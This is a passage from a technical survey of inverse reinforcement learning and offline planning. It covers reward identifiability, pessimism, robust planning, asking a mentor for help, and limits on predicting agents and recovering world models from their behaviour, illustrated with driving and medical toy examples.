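Reddy and colleagues vary the expert's goals to infer its beliefs. A learner can also infer the expert's goal by watching the expert pursue it in different environments, if the learner knows the dynamics and can assume that the expert knows them too.

One environment leaves a great deal open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any observed soft policy and any choice of state values $V$, exactly one reward explains the behaviour:

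$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

With 25 states and four actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy provides only 75 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the 25 state values can be anything. An expert may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the value of the states it leads to, and the policy reflects only the sum of the two.

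A second environment can separate these two reasons. If a driver takes the coast road to the harbour, we can't tell whether the driver likes the coast or wants to reach the harbour. If the driver still takes the coast road in a town where it leads somewhere else, the driver probably likes the coast. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward, up to a constant added everywhere, if their dynamics differ enough. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future differently. In the 25-state example, each state and action gives one equation, so there are 100 equations for 50 unknown state values.

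Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. The test counts the independent columns of a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics. For 25 states, the reward is fixed up to a constant exactly when 49 of the 50 columns are independent. Even small errors in the dynamics can change this count, so a learner that has only estimated them can get the wrong answer. Rolland and colleagues provide a separate condition for estimated dynamics.

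Rolland and colleagues also prove that a learner cannot identify some rewards, however many experts it observes. This happens when part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. An expert who enjoys sunny days behaves the same as one who doesn't, since neither can change the weather. Not knowing this preference is harmless as long as the weather stays outside the expert's control. They therefore also work out when a reward that isn't fully determined still leads to the best behaviour in a new environment.

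These results seem to contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who argue that more environments can't resolve the ambiguity, but the learners make different assumptions. Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues assume that the experts follow the soft policy and know the dynamics of their environments. If a driver wrongly believes that roads to markets are always blocked, the driver will avoid markets in every town, and a learner that assumes the driver knows the roads will become more certain with each new town that the driver dislikes markets.

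### Choosing where to watch

Expert time is expensive, so the learner should choose carefully which environments to request demonstrations in. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts by observing the expert in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the reward. It then picks the environment that would add the most new information.

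Suppose the learner has 100 units of information about the value of the harbour and 1 unit about the market. One environment would add 50 units about the harbour, and another would add 2 about the market. The first is a 50% gain and the second a 200% gain, so the method selects the second.

After the first phase, the largest loss in any of the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Having more environments to choose from lengthens the first phase but doesn't slow later improvement. In a new environment, part of the loss may never disappear, because good behaviour there can depend on rewards that none of the available environments reveal.

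In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with the same three goals but different walls. A faster version that skipped the method's first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The full method caught up with the faster version only after about 60 demonstrations, so the first phase that the proof requires seems longer than necessary in practice. The choice of environment matters less when the environments all differ from each other by about the same amount. In such sets, the largest loss across 1,000 new environments was 0.029 for the faster version and 0.032 for the learner that took them in turn. In more uneven sets, the largest losses were 0.126 and 0.196.

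The method often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. An expert who knows this wanders at random, which shows that they have no preference among the other cells. But an expert who doesn't know that the goals are blocked will walk towards them and stop at the wall. The learner would then infer that the expert likes the cells beside the wall. If the expert's beliefs are wrong, the most informative environments can therefore mislead the learner the most.

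### An expert who is still learning

All these methods assume that the expert's beliefs stay the same during the recordings. Suppose the driver who prefers the market finds on the tenth trip that the road is open, and from then on believes that it always is. The market road is then worth 10 to the driver and the harbour road 5, so the driver goes to the market on more than 99% of later trips. Over 20 trips, about 11 will be to the market. A learner that pools all 20 will estimate $b \times m$ at about 5.2, although the true value was 2.8 before the discovery and 10 after it.

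In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) treat the person's beliefs as a state that changes with each new observation. They estimate both the starting beliefs and the rule by which the beliefs change, using only data on what the person did and what happened next. Since the person may act on different beliefs at every step, an exact solution would require solving a new planning problem each time. They avoid this by approximating the dynamics as linear and the reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the person's policy under any beliefs.

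The researchers used the fitted model to plan robot movements that teach people how the robot behaves. In a study with a robot arm, these movements helped participants control the arm better. The same approach can describe someone whose goals or preferences change, but whoever applies it has to decide in advance which of these the person is learning about. The method can therefore track a change in beliefs or in goals, but it can't determine which of the two has changed.

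The timing of a change in behavior can sometimes help show whether a mistaken belief or a different goal explains an expert's earlier choices. If a driver starts going to a market immediately after discovering that the road there is open, this suggests that the driver had wanted to go there all along. The discovery would have made no difference to a driver who disliked the market. To use this evidence, the learner needs recordings from when the expert was still making mistakes, which collectors of expert demonstrations usually leave out.

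## Planning and acting where the model is a guess

Even a learner that carefully separates the expert's beliefs from the expert's goals still has to guess parts of the transition model, and eventually a plan will depend on one of those guesses. The learner can then avoid the region the demonstrations don't cover, plan for the worst model that fits the data, or ask the expert what to do.

### Avoiding what the data don't cover

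Suppose drug A worked for 240 of 400 patients, and drug C, which clinicians rarely use, worked for three of four. A planner that compares these rates will choose drug C, at 75%, over drug A, at 60%. But four patients are too few to estimate drug C's success rate precisely. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, gives a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 67% for drug A and 7% to 100% for drug C. A learner that follows the principle of *pessimism* compares the lower ends of these intervals and chooses drug A.

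This caution matters more when there are many rarely used options. If drug C really works 30% of the time, it has an 8% chance of succeeding in at least three of four uses. With ten such drugs, the chance that at least one does so is 58%.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain what pessimism guarantees. Let $R(c)$ be the true success rate of any option $c$, let $R^-(c)$ be the lower end of its interval, and let $\hat a$ be the option the learner chooses. If the intervals contain the true rates, then $R(\hat a) \ge R^-(\hat a) \ge R^-(c)$, so

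$$R(c) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(c) - R^-(c).$$

The learner's choice is worse than any given option by at most the amount the learner underestimated that option. The interval for drug A is 14 points wide, so the learner's choice is at most 14 points worse than drug A. For drug C, the same bound can be as large as 93 points. If drug C always works, the learner gives up 40 points by choosing drug A, and it can never discover this loss from more recordings of drug A.

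A similar guarantee holds for whole policies. For any candidate policy $\pi$, Jiang and Xie show that the pessimistic learner's policy falls short of it by at most, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded transitions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $|F|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, and the candidate value functions must include each policy's true value function. $C_\pi$ is the coverage coefficient of $\pi$ over state-action pairs. The data need to cover only the policy used for comparison, a condition called *single-policy coverage*. Without pessimism, the bound contains the largest coefficient of any candidate policy, so one candidate policy that uses an unrecorded action makes the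 bound infinite.

The driver who always takes the mountain road has a coefficient of 10, so the bound is about 3.2 times as large as for the expert's own routes. The bound is infinite for a driver who uses the tunnel, so the learner may do far worse than that driver. When all the recordings come from one competent expert, the well-covered policies are mostly variations on what the expert did. Pessimism then protects the learner from errors in its guesses, but it doesn't help with a transfer task that needs an action missing from the recordings.

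Pessimism maximises the guaranteed return, but a cautious planner could instead minimise the largest possible regret, which is how much worse its choice could turn out than the best alternative. Suppose drug A works 60% of the time and drug C works somewhere between 20% and 100% of the time. Always giving either drug could turn out 40 percentage points worse than always giving the other. Choosing by a coin flip limits the expected loss to 20 points, but it guarantees a success rate of only 40%, compared with 60% for always giving drug A. Jiang and Xie give an example of this kind, in which the two rules lead to different choices.

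### An uncertainty penalty with a learned reward

In large environments, learners usually apply pessimism by lowering the reward wherever the model is uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common measure is how much several separately trained models disagree. It misses errors that all the models share.

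In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) use such a penalty while learning the expert's reward. Besides the demonstrations, their learner has a wider set of recorded transitions, which can come from less skilled behaviour. It first fits several neural-network models to these transitions and calculates a penalty $U(s,a)$, which is negative where the models are uncertain. It then looks for the reward that makes the expert's choices most probable under a soft policy with the action values

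$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + U(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

In each round, the learner improves its policy slightly under the current reward. It then compares an expert's trajectory with one the policy produces in the model, and changes the reward to favour the expert's. Unlike in SERD, the expert's choices don't change the transition model $\hat P$.

The learner maximises a convenient substitute $\hat L$ for the true log-likelihood $L$. The substitute uses the value of the state the expert actually reached, where the exact formula uses the model's prediction of that value. The two therefore differ only through errors on the steps the expert took:

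$$|L - \hat L| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, C_v}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^E}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big|\Big],$$

where $P$ is the real dynamics, $d^E$ describes how often the expert visits each pair, and $C_v$ is a constant. With a discount of 0.95 and an average error of 0.01, the gap is at most $0.19\,C_v$. The simulation lemma, in contrast, needs small errors on every pair.

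To keep the average error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ in a discrete environment, it is enough to have

$$\frac{c^2\,|\Omega|\,|S^E|}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|\Omega|}{\delta}$$

transitions, divided evenly among the pairs the expert visits. There are $|\Omega|$ such pairs and $|S^E|$ expert-visited states, and $c$ depends on $\delta$. Suppose the expert only ever uses 38 pairs in 30 states. If $c$ is 1, an average error of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 756,000 transitions. The number of pairs the expert never uses makes no difference.

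This guarantee means only that the learned reward explains the expert's choices almost as well as any reward could within the learned model. The learned reward may still differ from the expert's, and errors about untried actions can distort it. The bound doesn't reflect these errors because they affect $L$ and $\hat L$ alike.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 5,000 expert demonstrations. The wider transitions came from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings. The "medium" data come from a partly trained controller, the "medium-replay" data from that controller's training, and the "medium-expert" data from a mix of partly trained and expert controllers. The table gives each average score as a share of the expert's, with the best of three competing methods in brackets.

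| Robot | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 70% (88%) | 87% (88%) | 95% (95%) |
| Half-cheetah | 63% (37%) | 76% (37%) | 92% (37%) |
| Walker | 74% (59%) | 74% (59%) | 78% (59%) |

The method was clearly best on the half-cheetah and the walker. On the hopper it never came first, and with medium data it came last, although its scores there varied widely between runs. It did best with the medium-expert data, which Zeng and colleagues say cover the expert's behaviour most completely. This fits the bound, but the sample requirement is for discrete environments, and these robots have continuous states.

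### When a penalty looks like a preference

A learner can also penalise action values directly, without a transition model. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, alternates between fitting action values to the current reward and fitting a reward to those values. When fitting the values, the program adds a penalty for each recorded state:

$$\alpha\Big[\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Minimising this raises the value of the recorded action and lowers the others. Apart from $\alpha$, the expression is the negative log-probability that the soft policy gives to the recorded action, which is what a soft reading of the expert's choices already minimises. If all the data come from the expert, the penalty therefore treats an action the expert rejected in the same way as one that is missing by chance.

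The penalty also affects the reward, because the program fits the reward to $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ using the penalised values. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in some state, the soft policy takes it 80% of the time, and $\alpha$ is 1. Under the loss Park defines, the penalty keeps the action's value 0.2 above what the current reward implies. The next fit then adds 0.2 to the reward, although the learner has observed nothing new.

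Park proves that the alternation converges if a change in the reward produces a smaller change in the next reward. This is a strong assumption because, with a discount of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward can add 100 to the values, and a flexible reward function can copy a change in one action's value in full. In the experiments, the method beat three others on three of four simulated robots when it had a single expert trajectory. But Park tested each reward by training a policy that could try actions in the simulator, so the scores are evidence that the rewards were useful, but not that a learner could plan safely from recordings alone.

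The method of Zeng and colleagues keeps $r$ and $U$ as separate functions, but the modelled expert's choices depend on their sum. Suppose actions $a$ and $b$ lead to the same place, and the expert dislikes $b$ by 2 points, so it takes $a$ about seven times as often. If the model is uncertain about $b$ and $U(s,b)$ is −2, equal rewards fit these choices exactly, and the learner misses the dislike. If the expert is instead indifferent and takes both actions equally often, the learner has to give $b$ a reward 2 points higher than $a$'s to cancel the penalty. Both errors arise because the modelled expert avoids whatever the learner is uncertain about, although the real expert may know $b$ well.

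More data on $b$ would reduce a penalty based on disagreement between models. But one penalty that Zeng and colleagues describe measures the variability that the models predict in the outcome. An action with unpredictable results would keep that penalty no matter how often the action appeared in the data.

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) defends deliberately putting the penalty into the reward. Suppose an action is worth 7.2 in total, and the learner estimates that 7.0 of this comes from later states, give or take 0.5. Without discounting, the immediate reward is then between −0.3 and 0.7. The method returns the lowest value, −0.3, because a later planner's performance guarantee holds only if the learned reward never exceeds the true one.

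This answers the objection for planning, but anyone who reads −0.3 as a sign that the expert dislikes the action will be misled. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) instead keeps a set of rewards that fit the data. In this example, it would be better to store the range from −0.3 to 0.7 and apply pessimism only when planning, so that the learner's uncertainty stays out of its description of the expert.

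### Planning for the worst model

The learner can avoid designing a penalty by deciding which transition models are possible and choosing the plan that does best under the worst of them. RAMBO, an algorithm Wei and colleagues cite, trains a policy against the worst dynamics outside the data. It was competitive with penalty methods and needed much less tuning.

Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, define the possible models by their distance from the *nominal* model $T^o$, the dynamics under which the recordings were made:

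$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T^o(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \varepsilon' \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The *total variation distance* $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how much probability moves from some next states to others. In the earlier goal-or-dead-end example, a set with $\varepsilon' = 0.1$ allows the success rate of action $a$ to fall from 0.8 to 0.7, which lowers the action's value from 7.2 to 6.3.

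The same distance makes little sense for an untried action $b$. If the learner guesses a success rate of 0.5, the set allows only rates between 0.4 and 0.6, although nobody has any data on $b$. A set that reflected this lack of data would allow every rate from 0 to 1. The worst model would then have $b$ always fail, and planning for that model would amount to avoiding $b$.

The expert's choices can narrow such a set. With a margin of 0.9, the expert's preference for $a$ limits the success rate of $b$ to at most 0.7. This doesn't change a pessimistic plan for the original task, since the worst case is still that $b$ always fails. But suppose the old dead end is worth 10 in a new task and the old goal is worth 0. Action $b$ reaches the dead end at least 30% of the time, so it is worth at least 2.7, while $a$ is worth only 1.8. A planner that uses the expert's choices can safely choose $b$,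 while one that ignores them would still avoid it. The advantage disappears if $b$ might also lead to a halfway state worth 5 in the original task, because $b$ could then meet the limit without ever reaching the dead end.

Agrawal and colleagues apply their set to a different problem, where the dynamics change after the recordings, for example because a robot becomes heavier. They start with a *behaviour foundation model*, which learns a large family of policies from exploratory recordings. The learner then picks the policy that best imitates a few expert demonstrations, and the robust version picks the one with the lowest worst-case imitation error.

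Suppose the expert spends 90% of the time on flat ground and 10% on slopes. Policy 1 has an imitation error of 1 on flat ground and 5 on slopes, and policy 2 has an error of 2 everywhere. Policy 1 has the lower average error, 1.4 compared with 2. But if new dynamics could increase the time on slopes to 30%, policy 1's average error could rise to 2.2, so the robust learner chooses policy 2.

The program solves formulas that only reweight states already in the demonstrations. If the expert never walked on ice, the worst case doesn't include ice. The method therefore protects against small changes that make rare situations common, but not against situations that nobody recorded.

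Small changes in the dynamics can still move a robot a long way from the expert's usual states. Agrawal and colleagues limit the shift in how often the expert visits each state to $\gamma\varepsilon'/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.99, an error of less than one percentage point per step allows a shift of 0.8, the size they use in their experiments. One version of their method considers any shift within this limit. A stricter version also requires the expert's arrivals in each state to match departures from it, which rules out visit patterns that no transition model could produce.

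They tested both versions on simulated walkers, four-legged robots and cheetahs under changes such as stronger gravity, doubled body mass and weaker motors. The stricter version usually scored highest, and its advantage over ordinary imitation grew with the size of the change. In one test with softer ground, smaller sets gave better results under the original dynamics but much worse ones after a large change. The robust versions were consistently ahead with a million transitions of exploratory data, but there was no clear winner with 100,000. Human demonstrations would be a harder test, because the "expert" here was itself a policy from the behaviour foundation model, which the learner could in principle imitate exactly.

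### Asking for help

Sometimes the learner has no covered alternative to fall back on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, no learner can reliably pick the right one.

Their learner can ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current state. To avoid asking every time, the learner has to apply old answers to new states, which requires an assumption called *local generalisation*. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action. For any two states $s$ and $s'$, the assumption is

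$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

Using the mentor's answer for a similar state therefore adds at most a small risk. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. If $L$ is 0.5 per millimetre, applying the mentor's answer for the first spot to the second adds at most five percentage points of risk.

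An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. Among the unfamiliar cases it has already asked about, the learner finds the closest one in which the mentor took that action. If that case is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the learner asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 mm and the mentor has recommended monitoring for a 3 mm spot and a biopsy for a 5 mm spot. For a 3.1 mm spot, the learner will monitor without asking if the algorithm proposes monitoring, but will ask the mentor if it proposes a biopsy. The learner also asks at random times to train the algorithm.

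Each time the learner acts without asking and its proposal differs from the mentor's choice, the added risk is at most $L\varepsilon$, so the total added risk is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of such mistakes. A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers the risk of each mistake but requires more questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon$ is set to suit a task of $T$ steps, the total added risk goes to zero as $T$ grows. The average reward lost per step and the share of steps with a question also go to zero.

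These guarantees are relative to the mentor, so if the mentor wrongly believes that a drug is dangerous, the learner will avoid it too. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, and that either the states are reasonably spread out or the class meets a stricter condition.

Progress can be extremely slow. If $n$ numbers describe a state, the limits on lost reward and questions per step shrink roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ in a task of $T$ steps. Halving them requires a task 16 times as long when $n$ is 1, and about four million times as long when $n$ is 10. In a task of a million steps, the random questions alone take up about 3% of steps when $n$ is 1 and 53% when $n$ is 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. Expert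 demonstrations could provide this data, since they show what the expert does in many states.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that asking the expert questions doesn't help an imitator in the worst case, but their learner can ask only during training. Plaut's learner can ask when it meets an unfamiliar state and apply the answer to similar states.

### When similar states behave differently

Suppose the cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, so that monitoring is safe for a 3 mm spot but adds a 30-point risk of catastrophe for a 3.1 mm spot. The learner in the example will still monitor the larger spot without asking, because the two spots look almost the same. For the assumption to hold here, $L$ would have to be at least 3 per millimetre. If the same jump happened between 3 mm and 3.01 mm, $L$ would have to be at least 30 per millimetre, and the guarantee would be ten times weaker.

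Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the state would place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need to know this description or the value of $L$, as long as it can measure how far a new state is from earlier ones. But to measure that distance correctly, it has to recognise that 3 mm is a threshold, which it may not know. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar states is still a major open problem. They also cite their earlier proof that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalisation, even if the mentor's policy is simple and the states are well spread out.

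Avoidance and worst-case planning can both miss a danger when the data is plentiful but leaves out something important. In the intensive-care data, a treatment may be safe for most patients in a condition but dangerous for those with a problem that the categories don't capture. With thousands of recorded visits, the learner would count this treatment as well covered, so it would apply almost no penalty, allow for only small errors in the model, and not ask about it.

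## What can be proved about situations never observed

Hidden differences between patients also limit what anyone can predict about a new situation. The lower bound for imitators came from having too few recordings, but the limits described here would remain even with infinitely many recordings.

### Predicting an agent in a changed environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who has unlimited records of an agent's decisions, their results and the agent's scores. The agent always makes the decision that is best according to its own world model. This model is a *structural causal model*, a list of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from other variables and unmeasured factors. An *intervention* replaces one of these rules with a fixed value, as a drug might hold blood pressure at a set level.

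The proofs assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where the observer watches it. The records must also include every decision, so no option, such as a drug, is left untried, and the observer has more information than most demonstrations provide.

In a new situation, the observer can rule out a decision if some other decision is better in every world model that fits the records. The agent is *weakly predictable* in that situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two options, the two definitions are equivalent.

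In their medical example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for patients whose blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which differ in ways that nobody measures:

| Patient type | Blood pressure level | Result of treatment 0 | Result of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ill | Well |
| 2 | 0 | Ill | Well |
| 3 | 0 | Well | Ill |
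| 4 | 1 | Well | Well |
| 5 | 0 | Ill | Ill |

The observer sees only how often each combination of blood pressure and result occurs under each treatment, not the types. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the observer can predict that the system will choose treatment 1.

Suppose the hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. In the records, only types 1 and 4 were at level 1, and they were there without the second drug. Whatever put them there may also affect how they respond to treatment. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for only half, which seems to favour treatment 1 even more, but types 2, 3 and 5 may respond differently at level 1.

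The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, so they still contribute 0.4 to the success rate of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0. The other 60% of patients could all do well on one treatment and badly on the other. The system's *preference gap* is the success rate it expects from treatment 1 minus the rate it expects from treatment 0. This gap could be as low as 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 or as high as (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The system may have a definite preference because it uses a single world model, but the observer can't tell which of the models that fit the records the system is using.

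Bellot and colleagues' first theorem turns this calculation into a general test. Scores lie between 0 and 1. For each decision $d$, the observer works out from the records what would happen in the old environment if the agent always chose it. Let $w_d$ be the share of cases in which the agent has the same information as in the case at hand and the variable naturally has the value that the intervention sets. Let $m_d$ be the average score in those cases, and $u_d$ the share of all cases in which the variable has some other value. The observer can rule out decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

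$$\frac{w_d\, m_d}{w_d+u_d} \;>\; \frac{w_{d^*} m_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{w_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}.$$

The fraction on the left is the lowest average score that $d$ could have after the intervention, and the one on the right is the highest that $d^*$ could have. In the worst case for the observer, the agent can't distinguish any of the cases that $u$ counts from the case at hand after the intervention, and those cases all score 0 under $d$ and 1 under $d^*$. If the agent has no information about the case, both denominators equal 1 and the test reduces to the subtraction in the example.

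If no pair of decisions passes the test, then any decision the observer might want to exclude is a good choice under some models that fit the records and not under others, so no analysis of the same records can exclude it.

Whether the observer can rule out a treatment depends heavily on how often the new condition occurs naturally. Suppose treatment 1 always works at level 1, treatment 0 works half the time there, and a share $q$ of patients are at level 1 without the second drug. The lowest possible gap is then $q - (0.5q + 1 - q)$, or $1.5q - 1$. The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of patients are naturally at level 1, and in the example 40% are.

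### Other changes and weaker assumptions

Records from several environments can narrow the range. Suppose the hospital plans to change patients' blood pressure and diet together, and an earlier trial changed only their diet. If 80% of the patients in that trial were at level 1, with the same success rates as before, the lowest possible gap is 0.2. The observer can then rule out treatment 0, provided the agent also knows the trial's results.

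Vague information about the change makes prediction harder. If the agent learns only that something now affects blood pressure differently, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. It helps somewhat if both know how common each blood pressure level is among the new patients. Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions about the agent, with these results for the medical example:

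| What the observer can assume | Possible preference gap |
|---|---|
| The original assumptions, with blood pressure held at level 1 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The agent's predictions may misplace up to 10% of the probability | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The agent pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the recorded recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| 90% of the new patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 to 1 |
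| Blood pressure works differently, in an unknown way | −1 to 1 |

The second row is an estimate from randomly sampled models. Misplacing 10% of the probability in the least favourable way gives a range of −0.6 to 0.9, so the sampled range is slightly too narrow. If the agent also ignores differences smaller than $\lambda$, the observer can rule out a decision only when the lowest possible gap is greater than $\lambda$.

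Knowledge of causes narrows the range. If the agent and the observer both know that no unmeasured factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, the recorded success rates at level 1 also apply to patients on the second drug. The gap is then 0.5, and the observer can predict treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that it also helps to assume only that no unmeasured factor affects both among patients who share some measured characteristic. But the records of blood pressure and results can't show whether either assumption is true.

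Some of the agent's beliefs are uncertain even in the original environment, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. From the overall success rates of 60% and 40% alone, treatment 1 might harm nobody, or it might harm 40% of all patients, who would have been cured by treatment 0. (These are the standard limits. The formula printed in the paper can't be right, since it implies certain harm when both treatments always work.) The records provide even less information about whether the agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. The range of possible differences always has width 1 and includes zero.

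### Recovering a world model by questioning the agent

A learner who can question the agent can find out much more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at enough different goals, a learner can recover the environment's transition probabilities from its policy. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a *regret* of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

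Suppose patients can relapse, so the low blood pressure state keeps returning, and the learner wants to know how often drug B stabilises them. The learner asks the agent to achieve either of two goals:

- Give drug B now. After that, in ten further uses of drug B, stabilise the patient at most $k$ times.
- Give drug A now. After that, in ten uses of drug B, stabilise the patient more than $k$ times.

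The opening drug doesn't count towards the ten uses and only shows which goal the agent has chosen. The learner needs only this first action, so nobody has to carry out the rest of the plan.

If drug B works 70% of the time, the chance of at most six successes in ten uses is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore starts with drug A when $k$ is 6 or less and with drug B when $k$ is 7 or more. The learner raises $k$ from 0 until the agent switches to drug B, then divides $k$ by ten to get an estimate of 70%. The switch always happens at the median number of successes, which is within one of the average. With $N$ uses of the drug, a perfect agent's choices thus give an estimate within $1/N$ of the true success rate.

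An agent with a regret of 50% may choose the less likely goal whenever that goal is at least half as likely as the other. In the example, its answers could change at 6, 7 or 8. Let $p$ be the true transition probability and $\hat p$ the estimate. For any regret below 100%, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}},$$

where each goal has $2N+1$ steps. If $p$ is 0.7 and $N$ is 100, the error is at most 5 percentage points for a regret of 20% and 14 for a regret of 90%. Quadrupling $N$ halves the bound, so even an agent that performs far below the best possible level reveals accurate probabilities if the goals are long enough. When the regret is small, the error shrinks roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{N} + 1/N$.

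The method can still miss rare events. Suppose drug B causes a severe reaction in one patient in 200. The chance of no reactions in 100 uses is 61%, so a perfect agent answers as it would if the reaction never happened, and the learner's estimate is zero. Only longer goals would reveal the reaction.

An agent's choices don't determine the transition probabilities if its goals concern only the next step. To stabilise a patient within the hour, an agent needs to know which drug is more likely to work, but not how likely. It would choose the same drug whether the success rates were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent for such goals doesn't need to have learned any transition probability.

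They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on varying amounts of experience. Agents with more experience could handle longer goals, and the average error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of goal length. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of the agents, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. With $N$ set to 100, however, a complete scan of this environment's 2,000 possible transitions would take about 200,000 questions.

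The theorem doesn't apply to a clinician who knows nothing about drug B, because that clinician would answer some of the questions badly and so wouldn't meet the competence condition. Checking the condition directly would mean watching the clinician pursue these goals, which involves giving drug B. Richens and colleagues add that if the agent is competent only by the standards of its own world model, the dynamics it believes in can be recovered from its answers to the same questions.

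### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always knows the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. When the agent randomises, the learner looks for the point at which the agent's more frequent first action changes. The regret must be below 50%, because an agent that always chooses between the two goals by a coin flip achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The error bound is also weaker. If $p$ is 0.7, $N$ is 100 and the regret is 20%, it is 8 percentage points instead of 5.

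The result for hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent, which seems surprising. It is possible because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that acts at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as required. The agent only has to know the transition probability to choose the better goal at the start, and it may achieve that goal without noticing.

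This works because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent can see, an agent for whom all states look the same could achieve them perfectly without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes also warns that the result might not hold if slow agents are penalised. We can therefore conclude little from the result about a clinician who must treat patients quickly using incomplete information.

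Cifuentes also found much simpler questions that work for agents that don't randomise. The learner asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If drug B works 70% of the time, the chance of three successes in a row is 34%, the chance of four is 24%, and the chance of a single failure is 30%. A perfect agent therefore prefers three successes to one failure, and one failure to four successes. These two answers place the success rate between 68% and 72%. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly as $\log N / N$. For imperfect agents, the goals must be about three times as long, and the proof requires regret below 50%.

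### Why the two results agree

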